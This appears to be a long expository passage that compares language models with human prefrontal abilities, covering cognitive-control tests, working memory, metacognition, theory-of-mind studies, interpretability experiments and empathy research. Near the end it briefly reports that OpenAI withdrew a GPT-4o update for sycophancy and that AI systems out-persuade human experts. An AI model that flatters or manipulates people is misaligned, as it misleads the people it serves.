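In *Challenging large language models’ “intelligence” with human tools* (2024), Loconte, Orrù and colleagues gave eight tests in Italian to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all released in 2022 or 2023. They compared the models’ scores with those of healthy people and treated a score below the fifth percentile as a sign of impairment.

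GPT-3.5, the first model behind ChatGPT, explained metaphors and idioms as well as most people do, scoring 35 and 36 out of 40. But it scored only 6 out of 14 for spotting absurdities, such as a farm with sunshine outside and rain inside, and 2 on a repeat of that test. It also made four errors when asked to finish 15 sentences with words that made no sense. Its results on the absurdity and sentence tests were both below the fifth percentile.

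All four models failed the Tower of London, a planning test in which a person moves beads between three pegs to match a target arrangement. GPT-3.5 scored 7 out of 36, below the first percentile, and the other three were also severely impaired, although GPT-4 was in the normal range on everything else. Most of these models could not take in pictures, so Loconte and colleagues described the beads in words. A description may be harder to work with than visible pegs, so poor planning may not fully explain the low scores.

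Some questions have an intuitive but wrong answer. When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Early AI models exhibit human-like errors but ChatGPT-4 outperforms humans* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study in which early models gave the intuitive wrong answers, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much more accurate.

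In December 2024, *Age against the machine* (Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz, 2024) reported chatbots' scores on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short screening test for dementia. Doctors usually count 26 or more out of 30 as normal. According to the abstract, reproduced in *Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2024), GPT-4o scored 26, GPT-4 and Claude scored 25, and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. Only GPT-4o passed the part of the Stroop test in which a word names one color but is printed in another.

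The abstract, quoted in Language Log's *Age against the machine*, also claims that "older" chatbots do worse, as older patients do. This comparison is misleading because a patient with dementia has lost abilities, while an older chatbot is an earlier product that never had them. BMJ Group (2024) stressed that every model failed at visual abstraction and executive tasks. But this part of the screening test asks people to copy a cube and draw a clock, so a model may fail because it processes images or draws poorly.

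### How a transformer uses context

A transformer works from its context window, the text it can process at one time, which includes the instructions, the conversation so far and the model's own output. It has no region set aside for holding a goal. GPT-4o's context window was 128,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025, *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*). Self-attention compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and takes most of its information from the tokens that match best.

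A language model can pick up a task from examples in its input. After "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", a good model continues with "late". After "hot → chaud, tall → grand, early →", it continues with "tôt", the French for "early". The model's parameters are the same in both cases, but the examples change the activity inside the network, which changes its response to "early". In Miller and Cohen's theory, prefrontal activity that represents a rule has a similar effect on the pathways between perception and action.

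Neuroscientists have a more detailed account, based on gating, of how people hold several things in mind. Separate clusters of prefrontal neurons act as addresses that store information. An input gate controls whether new information enters an address, and an output gate controls which address influences the response. Two structures deep in the brain, the basal ganglia and the thalamus, open and close the gates.

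Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, adapted a human memory task to test whether a transformer would learn a mechanism similar to frontostriatal gating. Each item contains a symbol, one of two memory addresses, and the instruction "store" or "ignore". The network must output "same" or "different" depending on whether the symbol matches the one last stored at that address. Suppose address 1 holds A, address 2 holds B, and the next item is A at address 2 with the instruction "ignore". The correct answer is "different", and address 2 still holds B.

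The network had only two layers of self-attention and no component designed for memory. After training on 100,000 sequences, it answered every test item correctly. Its first layer combined the parts of each item, and the second gave 87% of its attention to items marked "store" and 0.4% to those marked "ignore".

To find out which signals caused this behaviour, Traylor and colleagues ran the network on two sequences that differed in one word, then copied a single internal signal from one run into the other. When they replaced the key of an item marked "store" with the key of the same item marked "ignore", the network's attention moved away from that item every time. When they substituted a query for the other address, the network read that address instead. The keys therefore acted like input gates and the queries like output gates.

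The resemblance has limits. A closed gate in the brain is thought to keep information out of memory, but the transformer keeps ignored items in its context window and gives them little weight. It can also use any item in that window, while a person can hold only a few things in mind. It was trained on each of the 100,000 sequences 60 times, far more practice than a person needs.

Traylor and colleagues then trained 20 more networks from different random starting points. Five scored 100%. The rest scored between 94% and 99.99%, but many of these failed the tests for gating, so a nearly perfect score doesn't prove that a network has learned the mechanism. The researchers also didn't test the networks with more addresses or new symbols, and they cite work in which similar transformers struggled with memory sequences unlike those in their training. So a transformer can learn something like prefrontal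 gating without a component built for it, but it doesn't always do so, and what it learns may not work in new situations.

### Dropping a rule that no longer works

Hao and colleagues gave a 64-card version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to three models from 2024. The rule changed after ten correct choices in a row. The models received the cards as pictures or as written descriptions, and either answered straight away or wrote out their reasoning first. Each model took the test ten times under each condition, and 30 healthy people aged 20 to 35 took it online. The table gives the average number of rules completed.

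| | Pictures, immediate answer | Words, immediate answer | Pictures, written reasoning | Words, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

People completed 4.7 rules on average, and all three models did about as well when they read descriptions and reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, the models failed almost completely. Each model's parameters and design were the same throughout, so failing in one condition doesn't show that a network lacks the ability. Written reasoning probably helps because it puts the model's current guess about the rule into the context window, where self-attention can use it. If so, the text serves part of the function that Miller and Cohen assign to sustained prefrontal activity.

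Given descriptions in words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also made fewer perseverative errors when it reasoned in writing, averaging 6.3 compared with 15.9 when it did not. People averaged 6.9. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because nobody can know that the rule has changed until a choice turns out to be wrong.

Poor vision only partly explains the failure with pictures. Claude identified every colour, shape and number correctly, yet completed almost no rules when it answered immediately. GPT-4o, however, nearly always counted six cards when there were five.

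The test is famous, so descriptions of it were probably in the models' training data. To check whether this affected the results, Hao and colleagues replaced the cards with planetary systems that differed in orbit, atmosphere and number of moons. The results were much the same, so the models were probably not repeating memorised answers, but they could still have learned the general form of the test.

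Hao and colleagues told the models that the rule would depend on colour, shape or number alone, never on a combination. People taking the standard test aren't told this. When the statement about combinations was removed, Gemini's score fell from 4.8 rules to 2.6 and GPT-4o's from 4.6 to 3.5, while Claude's fell only to 4.7. Nobody provides a list of possible rules in everyday life, so the higher scores probably overestimate how well Gemini and GPT-4o would adapt.

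Hao and colleagues also told the models to act like someone with a particular frontal problem. Claude completed only 1.5 rules when playing a person with poor inhibition. They take such results as a sign that the models may be organised somewhat like the brain. A simpler explanation is that the models were imitating descriptions of such patients in their training data. Hao and colleagues also warn that the models may have been reproducing stereotypes.

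Newer models do well on a similar card-sorting test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Here a rule was complete after five correct choices in a row, and its score was 5 divided by the number of choices it took. Eleven people averaged 0.78 from memory and 0.84 when they could see their earlier choices, as the models always could. More models reached the human range on card sorting than on the study's other two tests.

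The weaker models' mistakes with pictures were more like those of frontal patients. Most came after the model had found the right rule, when it stopped following it or returned to one it had already eliminated.

### Resisting the obvious answer

In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 47 models 4,410 tasks in which two sources of information either agreed or conflicted. Some were ordinary Stroop tasks, and others used realistic pictures, such as a tennis racket with the word "skateboard" printed over it. On the simpler tasks, accuracy averaged 85% when the sources agreed and 57% when they conflicted. On harder versions with an extra conflict, the figures were 63% and 30%.

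In the paper's title, "computation" means a model's number of parameters, not the time it spends reasoning. On the simpler tasks, conflict between the sources hurt small models much more than large ones, which did about equally well with and without it. On the harder tasks, small models did no better than guessing. Large models beat chance on these tasks when the sources agreed but did worse than chance when they conflicted.

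Wang and colleagues compare this dip with published results from people forced to answer within about 400 milliseconds, who also score below chance before they have had time to resolve a conflict. The researchers conclude that control can emerge through scaling, without a component designed for it. By contrast, the 1990 simulation of the Stroop task had special units to represent the instruction.

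If Wang and colleagues are right, premise 3 is wrong about this function, because larger networks gain control that smaller ones lack. But the 47 models differed in design and training as well as size, so size may not explain the whole improvement. Wang and colleagues also argue that the dip rules out superficial shortcuts. That isn't quite right, because a model that always answered with the printed word would also show a dip, being correct when the word matched the picture and wrong when it didn't. Even the largest models did not recover fully on the harder tasks, whereas people do when they have enough time.

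*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 models with people who had taken versions of the same tests. The models had 0.36 to 141 billion parameters, and their developers had made those parameters public. The table gives the averages for three of the tests.

| Test | Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop | Correct when word and colour agree | 98% | 93% |
| Stroop | Correct when they conflict | 93% | 56% |
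| 2-back | False matches on ordinary letters | 7% | 33% |
| Digit span | Nine digits repeated correctly in order | 33% | 75% |
| Digit span | Three digits repeated correctly backwards | 96% | 61% |

On conflicting Stroop trials, the models answered with the word instead of its colour 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people, even though the models had no time limit and received the colour as a written label. However, 51 of the 54 models answered without reasoning first, which severely impaired performance in Hao and colleagues' card-sorting test. The results are therefore good evidence about models that answer immediately, but weaker evidence about models that reason first.

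Model size was closely related to a general factor in the scores, but larger models did not consistently behave more like people. Scaling may therefore improve a model's performance without making its errors more like people's.

### Memory that stays in view

In the 2-back test, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter two places earlier. People have to remember the letters, but the models in Hou and colleagues' study had all of them in their context window, so forgetting does not explain the models' many false matches. Most of the models also did not distinguish well between a true match and a letter that matched one at the wrong distance. Only the three models that reasoned before answering did this better than people. Hou and colleagues cite work suggesting that models can fail n-back tests because they misunderstand the task.

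A model can repeat nine digits more reliably than a person because the digits are still in its input, so its score doesn't measure how much it can remember. Repeating digits backwards requires rearranging them, and the models did worse than people at this even with only three digits.

Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar contrast in a search task. The player opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that has not yet held it. A perfect score is 1, and the score drops when the player opens a box that can't contain the token. People averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 with a record of past moves. The models always had the record, but several scored close to zero on the harder version when it was shown as pictures. GPT-5 improved from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the pictures, although the text contained no new information.

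People had trouble remembering the moves. The models had trouble using moves they could already see, especially when the moves were shown in pictures. Even good models were inconsistent. Gemini 3 Pro scored a perfect 1 on the easier picture version and averaged 0.79 on the harder one, with large differences between three identical runs.

The third test was a version of Raven's matrices, the kind of puzzle that reveals lower fluid intelligence in many frontal patients. In earlier research, people scored about 81% on the picture version. Haznitrama and colleagues also made a version from letters and symbols, with eight answer choices per puzzle. Nine people averaged 43% on it, GPT-5 scored 54%, and Grok 4 Fast scored 69%. The puzzles were newly generated, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers.

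This result is impressive, but it depended on the answer format. When the models had to write an answer instead of choosing one, GPT-5 rose to 61%, while Grok 4 Fast fell to 56% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56% to 39%. On the multiple-choice version, models whose written reasoning could be switched off did better without it, perhaps because the reasoning produced arguments for one of the wrong options.

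Planning over long periods is harder to test. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI needs a memory for past events, accepts that planning has improved greatly in models trained for reasoning. The severe failures on the Tower of London in 2023 are therefore a poor guide to current models. But the paper argues that a model can plan only within its context window, and that writing a 1,000-page book or finishing a year-long project would require consistency beyond that limit. By this argument, models lack something more like a hippocampus than a prefrontal cortex.

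### Insight

Loconte and colleagues tested insight with word puzzles. A person sees three words and must find a fourth that goes with all of them. For "same", "tennis" and "head", the answer is "match". GPT-3.5 solved 21 of 122 puzzles in Italian, at the low end of the normal range, and GPT-4 scored well within that range. People had 15 seconds for each puzzle, while the models had no time limit.

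These puzzles measure only part of what psychologists mean by insight. A model trained on billions of sentences may find the answer through word associations, without changing how it represents the problem. The matchstick equations that patients with lateral frontal damage solved well are a better test, because a person has to give up an assumption about what can move.

Models that reason in writing sometimes appear to have sudden insights. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published an example in which its model stopped partway through an algebra problem, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and started again. Such a statement doesn't show that the model had an insight, and the new approach may be no better than the old one. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), Liv d'Aliberti and Manoel Horta Ribeiro examined more than a million written solutions and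 found that changes of approach were rare and seldom improved accuracy. Prompting a model to reconsider when it was uncertain did help, so reconsidering can be useful even if models rarely do it well on their own.

New mathematics is a stronger test, because nobody can look up the answer. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system for writing formal proofs, solved problem 728 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerns when one product of factorials divides another. Lean, a program that checks every logical step, verified the proof. But Erdős's wording was ambiguous, so people had to work out which statement he probably meant.

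The mathematician Terence Tao described the solution as more or less autonomous, but noted that others had proved similar results by similar methods. The proof is evidence against the claim that solving a new problem requires a prefrontal cortex. It is weaker evidence of insight in the psychological sense, since adapting a known method may not require seeing the problem differently.

### Knowing what it doesn't know

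Siegel uses "insight" to mean self-knowledge, which includes knowing how far to trust one's own judgement. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, argue that AI is particularly weak at this. They call the ability metacognition, and describe it as modelling one's own thinking and using that model to think better. In one of their examples, an eminent cardiologist consults a junior colleague because she realises the colleague knows more about a patient's history.

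Johnson and colleagues accept that some models have simple forms of metacognition, such as the ability to sort mathematical problems by the method needed to solve them. But models often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance, and they have a poor understanding of their own goals, their abilities and the strength of their evidence. Johnson and colleagues suggest training models in these skills or changing their design, so the paper doesn't treat these weaknesses as permanent limits of machines.

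Hou and colleagues measured one part of this ability in 2026. They asked models general knowledge questions in French, each with two possible answers, and how confident they were in their answers. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. People scored 0.71 and the models averaged 0.57. In another test, the models had to place a high or low bet on each answer, and 37 of the 54 models always placed the same bet.

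A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and these probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's confidence ratings did. The network may therefore contain information about the model's reliability that has little effect on its stated confidence. Training might correct this without adding a new component.

People's reports about themselves aren't always reliable either. Johnson and colleagues mention the theory that people don't observe the reasons for their decisions but make up a plausible story afterwards. If that is right, a model that explains itself by constructing a story is doing what people do, although the story still needs to be accurate enough to guide the model's next actions.

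### The same score by a different route

A test designed for people can mislead when given to a language model. To score GPT-3.5, Loconte and colleagues had to treat it as a well-educated adult and correct its results for age and schooling. In a person, a low score on a frontal test is a warning sign because it usually accompanies problems such as trouble managing a job or a household. Nobody has shown that the same score predicts the same problems in a model.

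Such comparisons assume that tests of a single human ability also measure a single ability in language models. Hou and colleagues checked this with 13 tests, grouped by the ability psychologists use them to measure. Digit span, 2-back and a third test, for example, formed the working memory group. If these tests measured one ability in language models, a model's results on two of them should help predict its result on the third. However, the groups predicted scores no more reliably than random groups of the same size. "Working memory" may therefore not refer to one ability in a model, even when the model passes every working memory test.

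Examining a network's internals can give better evidence of how it works. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied several small models, mainly one with about 2 billion parameters. They grouped internal features that responded to similar tasks into 270 clusters, and found partly similar clusters in the other models. They then suppressed clusters one after another. Suppressing a cluster linked to an ability damaged that ability more than suppressing an unrelated cluster did.

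This is much like a lesion study, except that the researchers can choose exactly where to do the damage and can reverse it. The results suggest that training produces some specialised parts in a network that started without any. The boundaries between those parts are less certain, because the researchers tried several numbers of clusters and chose 270 as the best.

Sun and colleagues also used the clusters to predict brain activity in people following ordinary language. The clusters predicted this activity better than standard measures of a model's activity did, and their predictions were best in association cortex, which includes much of the prefrontal cortex and parts of the temporal and parietal lobes. The brain and the model therefore respond to some of the same features of language, but they may use those features differently. Sun and colleagues do not claim that the clusters are equivalent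 to brain regions.

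## Tests of social understanding and empathy in language models

Researchers study social understanding in language models the same way they study cognitive control, by giving the models psychological tests and by altering the networks directly. The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. Suppose you and Tom see a jar on a table. Tom leaves the room, and you move the jar to a cupboard. Tom still thinks the jar is on the table, because he didn't see you move it. Children under four usually say he thinks it is in the cupboard.

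A model could answer correctly without considering Tom, for example by naming the first place in the story. A good test therefore includes versions where such shortcuts fail. If Tom watches through the window while you move the jar, the correct answer becomes the cupboard, even though the story names the same places in the same order.

### The early dispute

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved most of the false-belief tasks he gave it. Within weeks, another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, showed that small changes to the tasks made the model fail. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of these changes. In the original story, a bag contains popcorn but is labelled "chocolate", so a character who reads the label without looking inside will expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn,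 but GPT-3.5 still answered that she expected chocolate.

For the final version of Kosinski's study, published in 2024, an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, which the models could not have memorised. Kosinski also added versions in which the character knew the truth, and gave credit for a task only if the model answered every version correctly. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds.

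The same year, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on tests of false beliefs and indirect requests, but worse at recognising a faux pas, such as a guest insulting curtains that the host has just bought. When asked whether the guest knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that it couldn't tell from the story. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it answered correctly. Llama 2 outscored people on the original questions, but mostly because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story. The original scores therefore underestimated GPT-4's ability to recognise a faux pas and overestimated Llama 2's.

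### Acting on a prediction

Harder tests exposed weaknesses in later models too. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance. In another, models played characters and wrote out each character's thoughts before the character spoke. Even strong models did worse than people, especially with false beliefs.

In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2025), Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues object to how most of these tests work. They distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what someone will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to that person. We assume that people who can make the prediction will also use it, so asking for the prediction is usually enough to test a person. They argue that this assumption fails for language models.

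Their simplest experiment was 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers measured how far each model's average score per round fell short of the best possible average. If the partner always plays rock, a player who always chooses paper averages 1 point, a shortfall of 0, while a player who chooses at random averages 0 points, a shortfall of 1.

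The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 predicted its partner's move correctly 92% of the time. Its shortfall was 0.86, not much better than random play, but would have been 0.12 if it had acted on those predictions. Mixtral, a newer model, predicted 97% of moves correctly and still had a shortfall of 0.54. A simple program that learned from the results of earlier rounds had a shortfall of 0.08.

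Llama 3's shortfall was still 0.24 when the researchers told it which move its partner was about to make, so poor prediction can't explain the shortfall. People with major frontal damage can also know a rule and fail to follow it, though the cause may not be the same.

A model that DeepSeek had trained to reason did better, with a shortfall of only 0.07. But it predicted the partner's move correctly just 64% of the time, so a model can also play well even when its predictions are poor. Against a partner that responded to the model's own previous moves, its shortfall in the same game was 0.91.

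Riemer and colleagues show convincingly that a model can answer correctly without acting sensibly. But their simplest game is a poor test of theory of mind, because an opponent that always plays rock has no beliefs to work out. A player could learn to beat it from rewards alone. An opponent that tries to anticipate the player makes a better test.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used opponents of this kind. In one game, the player is an employee who chooses each day whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Shirking benefits the employee only if the employer doesn't inspect. A program played the employer and took account of how the player would react to it. Some models received plain instructions, and others had to predict the employer's choice before making their own. The table gives average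 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Player | Plain instructions | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | 0.45 |

GPT-5 did about as well as people without being prompted to think about the employer. The older models needed that prompt, but much of their gain probably came from shirking less often rather than from understanding the employer better. With plain instructions, DeepSeek had shirked in almost 99% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 95%, which made them easy to catch. The prompt raised DeepSeek's and Gemini's scores even though DeepSeek's predictions about the employer were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse.

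The second game was rock, paper, scissors against three programs. The simplest did not model the player's thinking, the next tried to predict the player's moves, and the most sophisticated accounted for the player predicting its moves. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three, by 1.58 standard deviations overall. It did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, whereas people did slightly worse.

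This comparison favoured GPT-5, because people had three seconds to choose and had to remember the earlier rounds, while GPT-5 could reread them in its context window. A fixed program is also predictable enough that a good pattern-finder could exploit it without any concept of a mind. To check what strategy GPT-5 was using, Sohail and colleagues fitted several mathematical models to its choices. Models in which the player reasons about the opponent's thinking fitted best in both games. But the best-fitting model did not fully describe GPT-5's choices in the employee game, since it predicted a switch between working and shirking in 43% of rounds and GPT-5 switched in 53%.

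GPT-5 adapted to opponents that were adapting to it, at least in short games with simple rules, so the failures that Riemer and colleagues found in older models are not a fixed limit of language models.

### Prefrontal neurons that track beliefs

Theory of mind also has a known correlate in single human brain cells. *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans* (Jamali, Grannan and colleagues, 2021) reports recordings from 212 neurons in the upper prefrontal cortex of 11 people undergoing brain surgery. The participants heard short stories like the one about Tom and the jar and answered questions about them.

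Some questions were about an outdated photograph instead of an outdated belief. For example, you and Tom photograph a jar on the table, you move the jar to the cupboard, and the question is where the jar is in the picture. The correct answer, on the table, no longer matches reality, as with a false belief, but the question isn't about what anyone thinks. Brain-imaging researchers often use the same control. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* gives an example in which an ice-cream van moves after Julia photographs it.

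Of the 212 neurons, 42 responded differently to questions about beliefs than to questions about photographs. At the statistical threshold the researchers used, chance would produce about five. A program could tell from the activity of these 42 neurons which kind of question a person was answering 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another group of 49 neurons, which could overlap with the first, distinguished false beliefs from true ones with 78% accuracy.

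Jamali and colleagues then checked whether the 49 neurons were responding to something simpler. The program that had learned to distinguish false beliefs from true ones did no better than chance at distinguishing outdated photographs from accurate ones. It also failed when people imagined having a false belief themselves. But it worked when Tom watched the move through a window, which made his belief true. The neurons were therefore tracking what another person knew, not just whether something in the story had changed.

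The program's accuracy was 72% on questions that the participants answered correctly and 56% on those they got wrong. This difference links the neurons to performance but doesn't show that performance depends on them. Jamali and colleagues later found that their electrodes had been further back and to the side than they first thought, near or outside the areas that imaging associates with theory of mind. Some of those areas are also outside the prefrontal cortex. *Relational vs representational social cognitive processing*, which combines many imaging studies, links thinking about beliefs to the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes as consistently as to the prefrontal cortex.

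### Finding and changing beliefs inside a network

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for beliefs inside networks by copying internal activity from one story to another, much as Traylor and colleagues had done with their memory task. They used stories such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked about the cup.

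When Anna believed the cup was blue in the first story and red in the second, copying one small part of the model's activity from the second story into the first changed its answer about the first story from "blue" to "red". Replacing a random part of the same size had no effect.

This part seems to hold a colour without recording whose version of events the colour belongs to, since changing it altered the network's answers about reality almost as strongly as its answers about beliefs. A different part acts as a switch that determines whether the network answers with Anna's version or the real one. When Steele and colleagues changed the switch, the network gave the other answer from the same story rather than a colour from the second story.

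The network can also infer a belief that the story doesn't state. If Anna sees Ben paint the cup blue but misses someone repainting it red, a capable model answers that she thinks it is blue. Changing which event the character saw changed the model's answer in 99% of cases. Steele and colleagues draw on work by Prakash and colleagues, who found that when a network reaches the question after such a story, it goes back to what the character saw.

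Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed to track what a character had seen, while three with about 7 billion succeeded. One of the small models scored 87%, but its accuracy depended heavily on which event came last in the story, which suggests that it was often repeating the most recent colour. Only one family of models included both sizes, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. Steele and colleagues also cite a study of 41 models by Trott and colleagues, in which larger models were more sensitive to what characters could know. For this ability at least, premise 3 looks wrong, although stories about coloured cups test only a very small part of social understanding.

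Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, tried to disable theory of mind in a network. They estimated how much each parameter affected performance on belief stories, then set the sensitive ones to an average value, except those that mattered most for ordinary text. In Llama-3-8B this changed about 240,000 of the 8 billion parameters, or 0.003%. The model's accuracy on false-belief stories fell from 66% to 32% when the stories were about containers, and from 48% to 20% when they were about moved objects. Over all eight types of story, including those with true beliefs, it fell from 62% to 49%. Wu and colleagues report that changing parameters at random had no effect.

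The drop is large for such a small change, but it is weak evidence that the altered parameters are responsible for theory of mind. The altered models also became worse at copying out text and, in most cases, at a general knowledge exam. Wu and colleagues trace the damage to how these networks encode the positions of words. That could explain the failures on false-belief tests, since a person who couldn't follow the order of words in a sentence would fail them too. In Jamba, which handles position differently, they found no set of parameters whose alteration did serious harm.

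A simple loss of theory of mind doesn't explain all the results. In another version of Llama-3-8B, trained to follow instructions, the damage raised accuracy on the container stories with false beliefs from 88% to 96%, but lowered it from 41% to 17% when the container was open. The damaged model seems to have relied more on the label, even when the character could see inside. Wu and colleagues also tried about 25 levels of damage for each model and reported the most harmful one, so a typical level would have done less harm.

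*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a control in which the researchers disabled other parts of the network. Disabling the parts linked to beliefs had no reliably different effect in small, medium and large models, though the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a moderate difference. Two methods of locating these parts agreed on only half the units. Steele and colleagues provide better evidence that networks represent beliefs, because they could change the model's answer in a predictable direction instead of just making it perform worse.

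### Recognising feelings and writing kind replies

In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave five standard tests of emotional intelligence to six language models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. A typical question is what someone probably feels, or what would help most, in a situation such as a colleague taking credit for their work. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the studies that originally validated the tests.

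The models and the people didn't take the tests under the same conditions, and the people weren't chosen for their skill with emotions. The questions were multiple-choice and stated everything relevant in words, while in a real conversation people have to notice cues such as a pause or a change of subject. Still, if the models have no feelings, their scores are good evidence that a system can judge many emotional situations without sharing the emotions.

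Writing a comforting reply is a different skill from understanding a social situation. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues collected 195 medical questions from a public internet forum, along with doctors' answers, and asked ChatGPT the same questions. Health professionals then rated the answers without knowing who had written them. They judged 45% of ChatGPT's answers to be empathetic or very empathetic, but only 5% of the doctors'. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 79% of their evaluations.

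Much of this gap may have come from effort. ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52, and unpaid doctors answering strangers have little reason to add a kind paragraph. The raters also weren't the patients. Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025) set AI a tougher comparison, with trained crisis workers, in four experiments with 556 people. Raters found the AI replies more compassionate, even when they knew which replies came from AI.

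Other experiments show that knowing a reply came from AI lowers its ratings. Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024) asked people to describe a difficult situation and then sent them a reply. AI replies made people feel more heard than human ones did, but people felt less heard when the researchers labelled a reply as coming from AI. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) used only AI replies and told some people that a human had written them. Those people rated the replies as more empathic and supportive. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling or care, and less for those that expressed understanding.

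These findings are compatible. The AI label makes a reply less comforting, but a well-written AI reply can score higher than a human one even with the label. The label probably matters because people relate to machines differently. *The Neuroscience of Human and Artificial Intelligence Presence* (Harris, 2023) reviews two decades of experiments in which people behaved differently towards humans and AI, and suggests, for example, that people care less about the impression they make on a machine.

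None of these ratings measures care, because a reply can please someone by agreeing with them when a good friend would object. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

Persuasion is another social effect that doesn't require care, since confidence tricksters can also be persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by researchers including Kobi Hackenburg, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reported that AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money.

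Such a system may not need to understand the person it is persuading. In an earlier study of about 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring a political argument to the individual made little difference, while filling it with factual claims made it much more persuasive. A model can produce facts faster than any human debater, so its success may come largely from knowledge and speed.

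### Feeling, caring and innate drives

A common objection is that language models have cognitive empathy at most. The psychologist Anat Perry argued in 2023 that this makes AI empathy a poor substitute. In her view, human empathy shows that someone has chosen to spend limited time and emotional energy on us, while a program can comfort millions of people at once without giving anything up.

Michael Inzlicht and colleagues replied in 2024 that AI's lack of human limits can be an advantage. People tire of sharing others' distress, and they empathize more readily with friends than with strangers. A machine that expressed empathy reliably might comfort people whom nobody else had the energy to help. The dispute is mainly about what empathy is worth to the person receiving it. Both sides could be right, and neither position affects whether a machine can be generally intelligent.

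The objection is stronger if feelings help people understand each other. The psychiatrist Jodi Halpern argues that a doctor's emotional response to a patient guides the doctor's attention. A doctor who feels a trace of the patient's fear might ask about something the patient hasn't mentioned. If so, a system without feelings could do well on a written test that supplies all the facts, yet miss important ones in conversation. To test this, researchers could have models and doctors interview the same patients and compare how many unspoken worries each group discovers.

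Even a perfect understanding of what others feel wouldn't make a system care about them. Some people with psychopathy can work out what others feel but are barely moved by it. In essays published since 2022, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers an explanation of where the motive to care comes from. He divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the whole cortex, learns nearly everything it knows during a person's life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that determine what feels good or bad.

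In Byrnes's account, the cortex learns to recognise that a friend is in pain, and thinking about that pain sets off a faint version of the same reaction in the observer. Innate circuits respond to that reaction and make the friend's suffering unpleasant and helping rewarding. Byrnes presents the details as a hypothesis. He thinks that enlarging the learning system would not supply these drives, because it would only get better at pursuing whatever the innate circuits reward. Similarly, a larger chess network trained only to win would play better chess, but it would not start playing for its opponent's enjoyment.

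If Byrnes is right, scale alone won't produce human social motives, but this does little to support the original argument. He places the crucial circuits outside the cortex, so the lack of a prefrontal cortex wouldn't explain why machines lack these motives. He also thinks a machine could be intelligent without them, and worries that it could be extremely capable and understand people well but not care what happens to them.

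The two people with prefrontal damage from infancy complicate Byrnes's account, because they did not develop normal social behaviour even though their known damage was to the cortex. Byrnes could answer that innate drives need the prefrontal cortex to connect them to a learned understanding of other people. That is plausible, but it would mean that human kindness depends on both systems.

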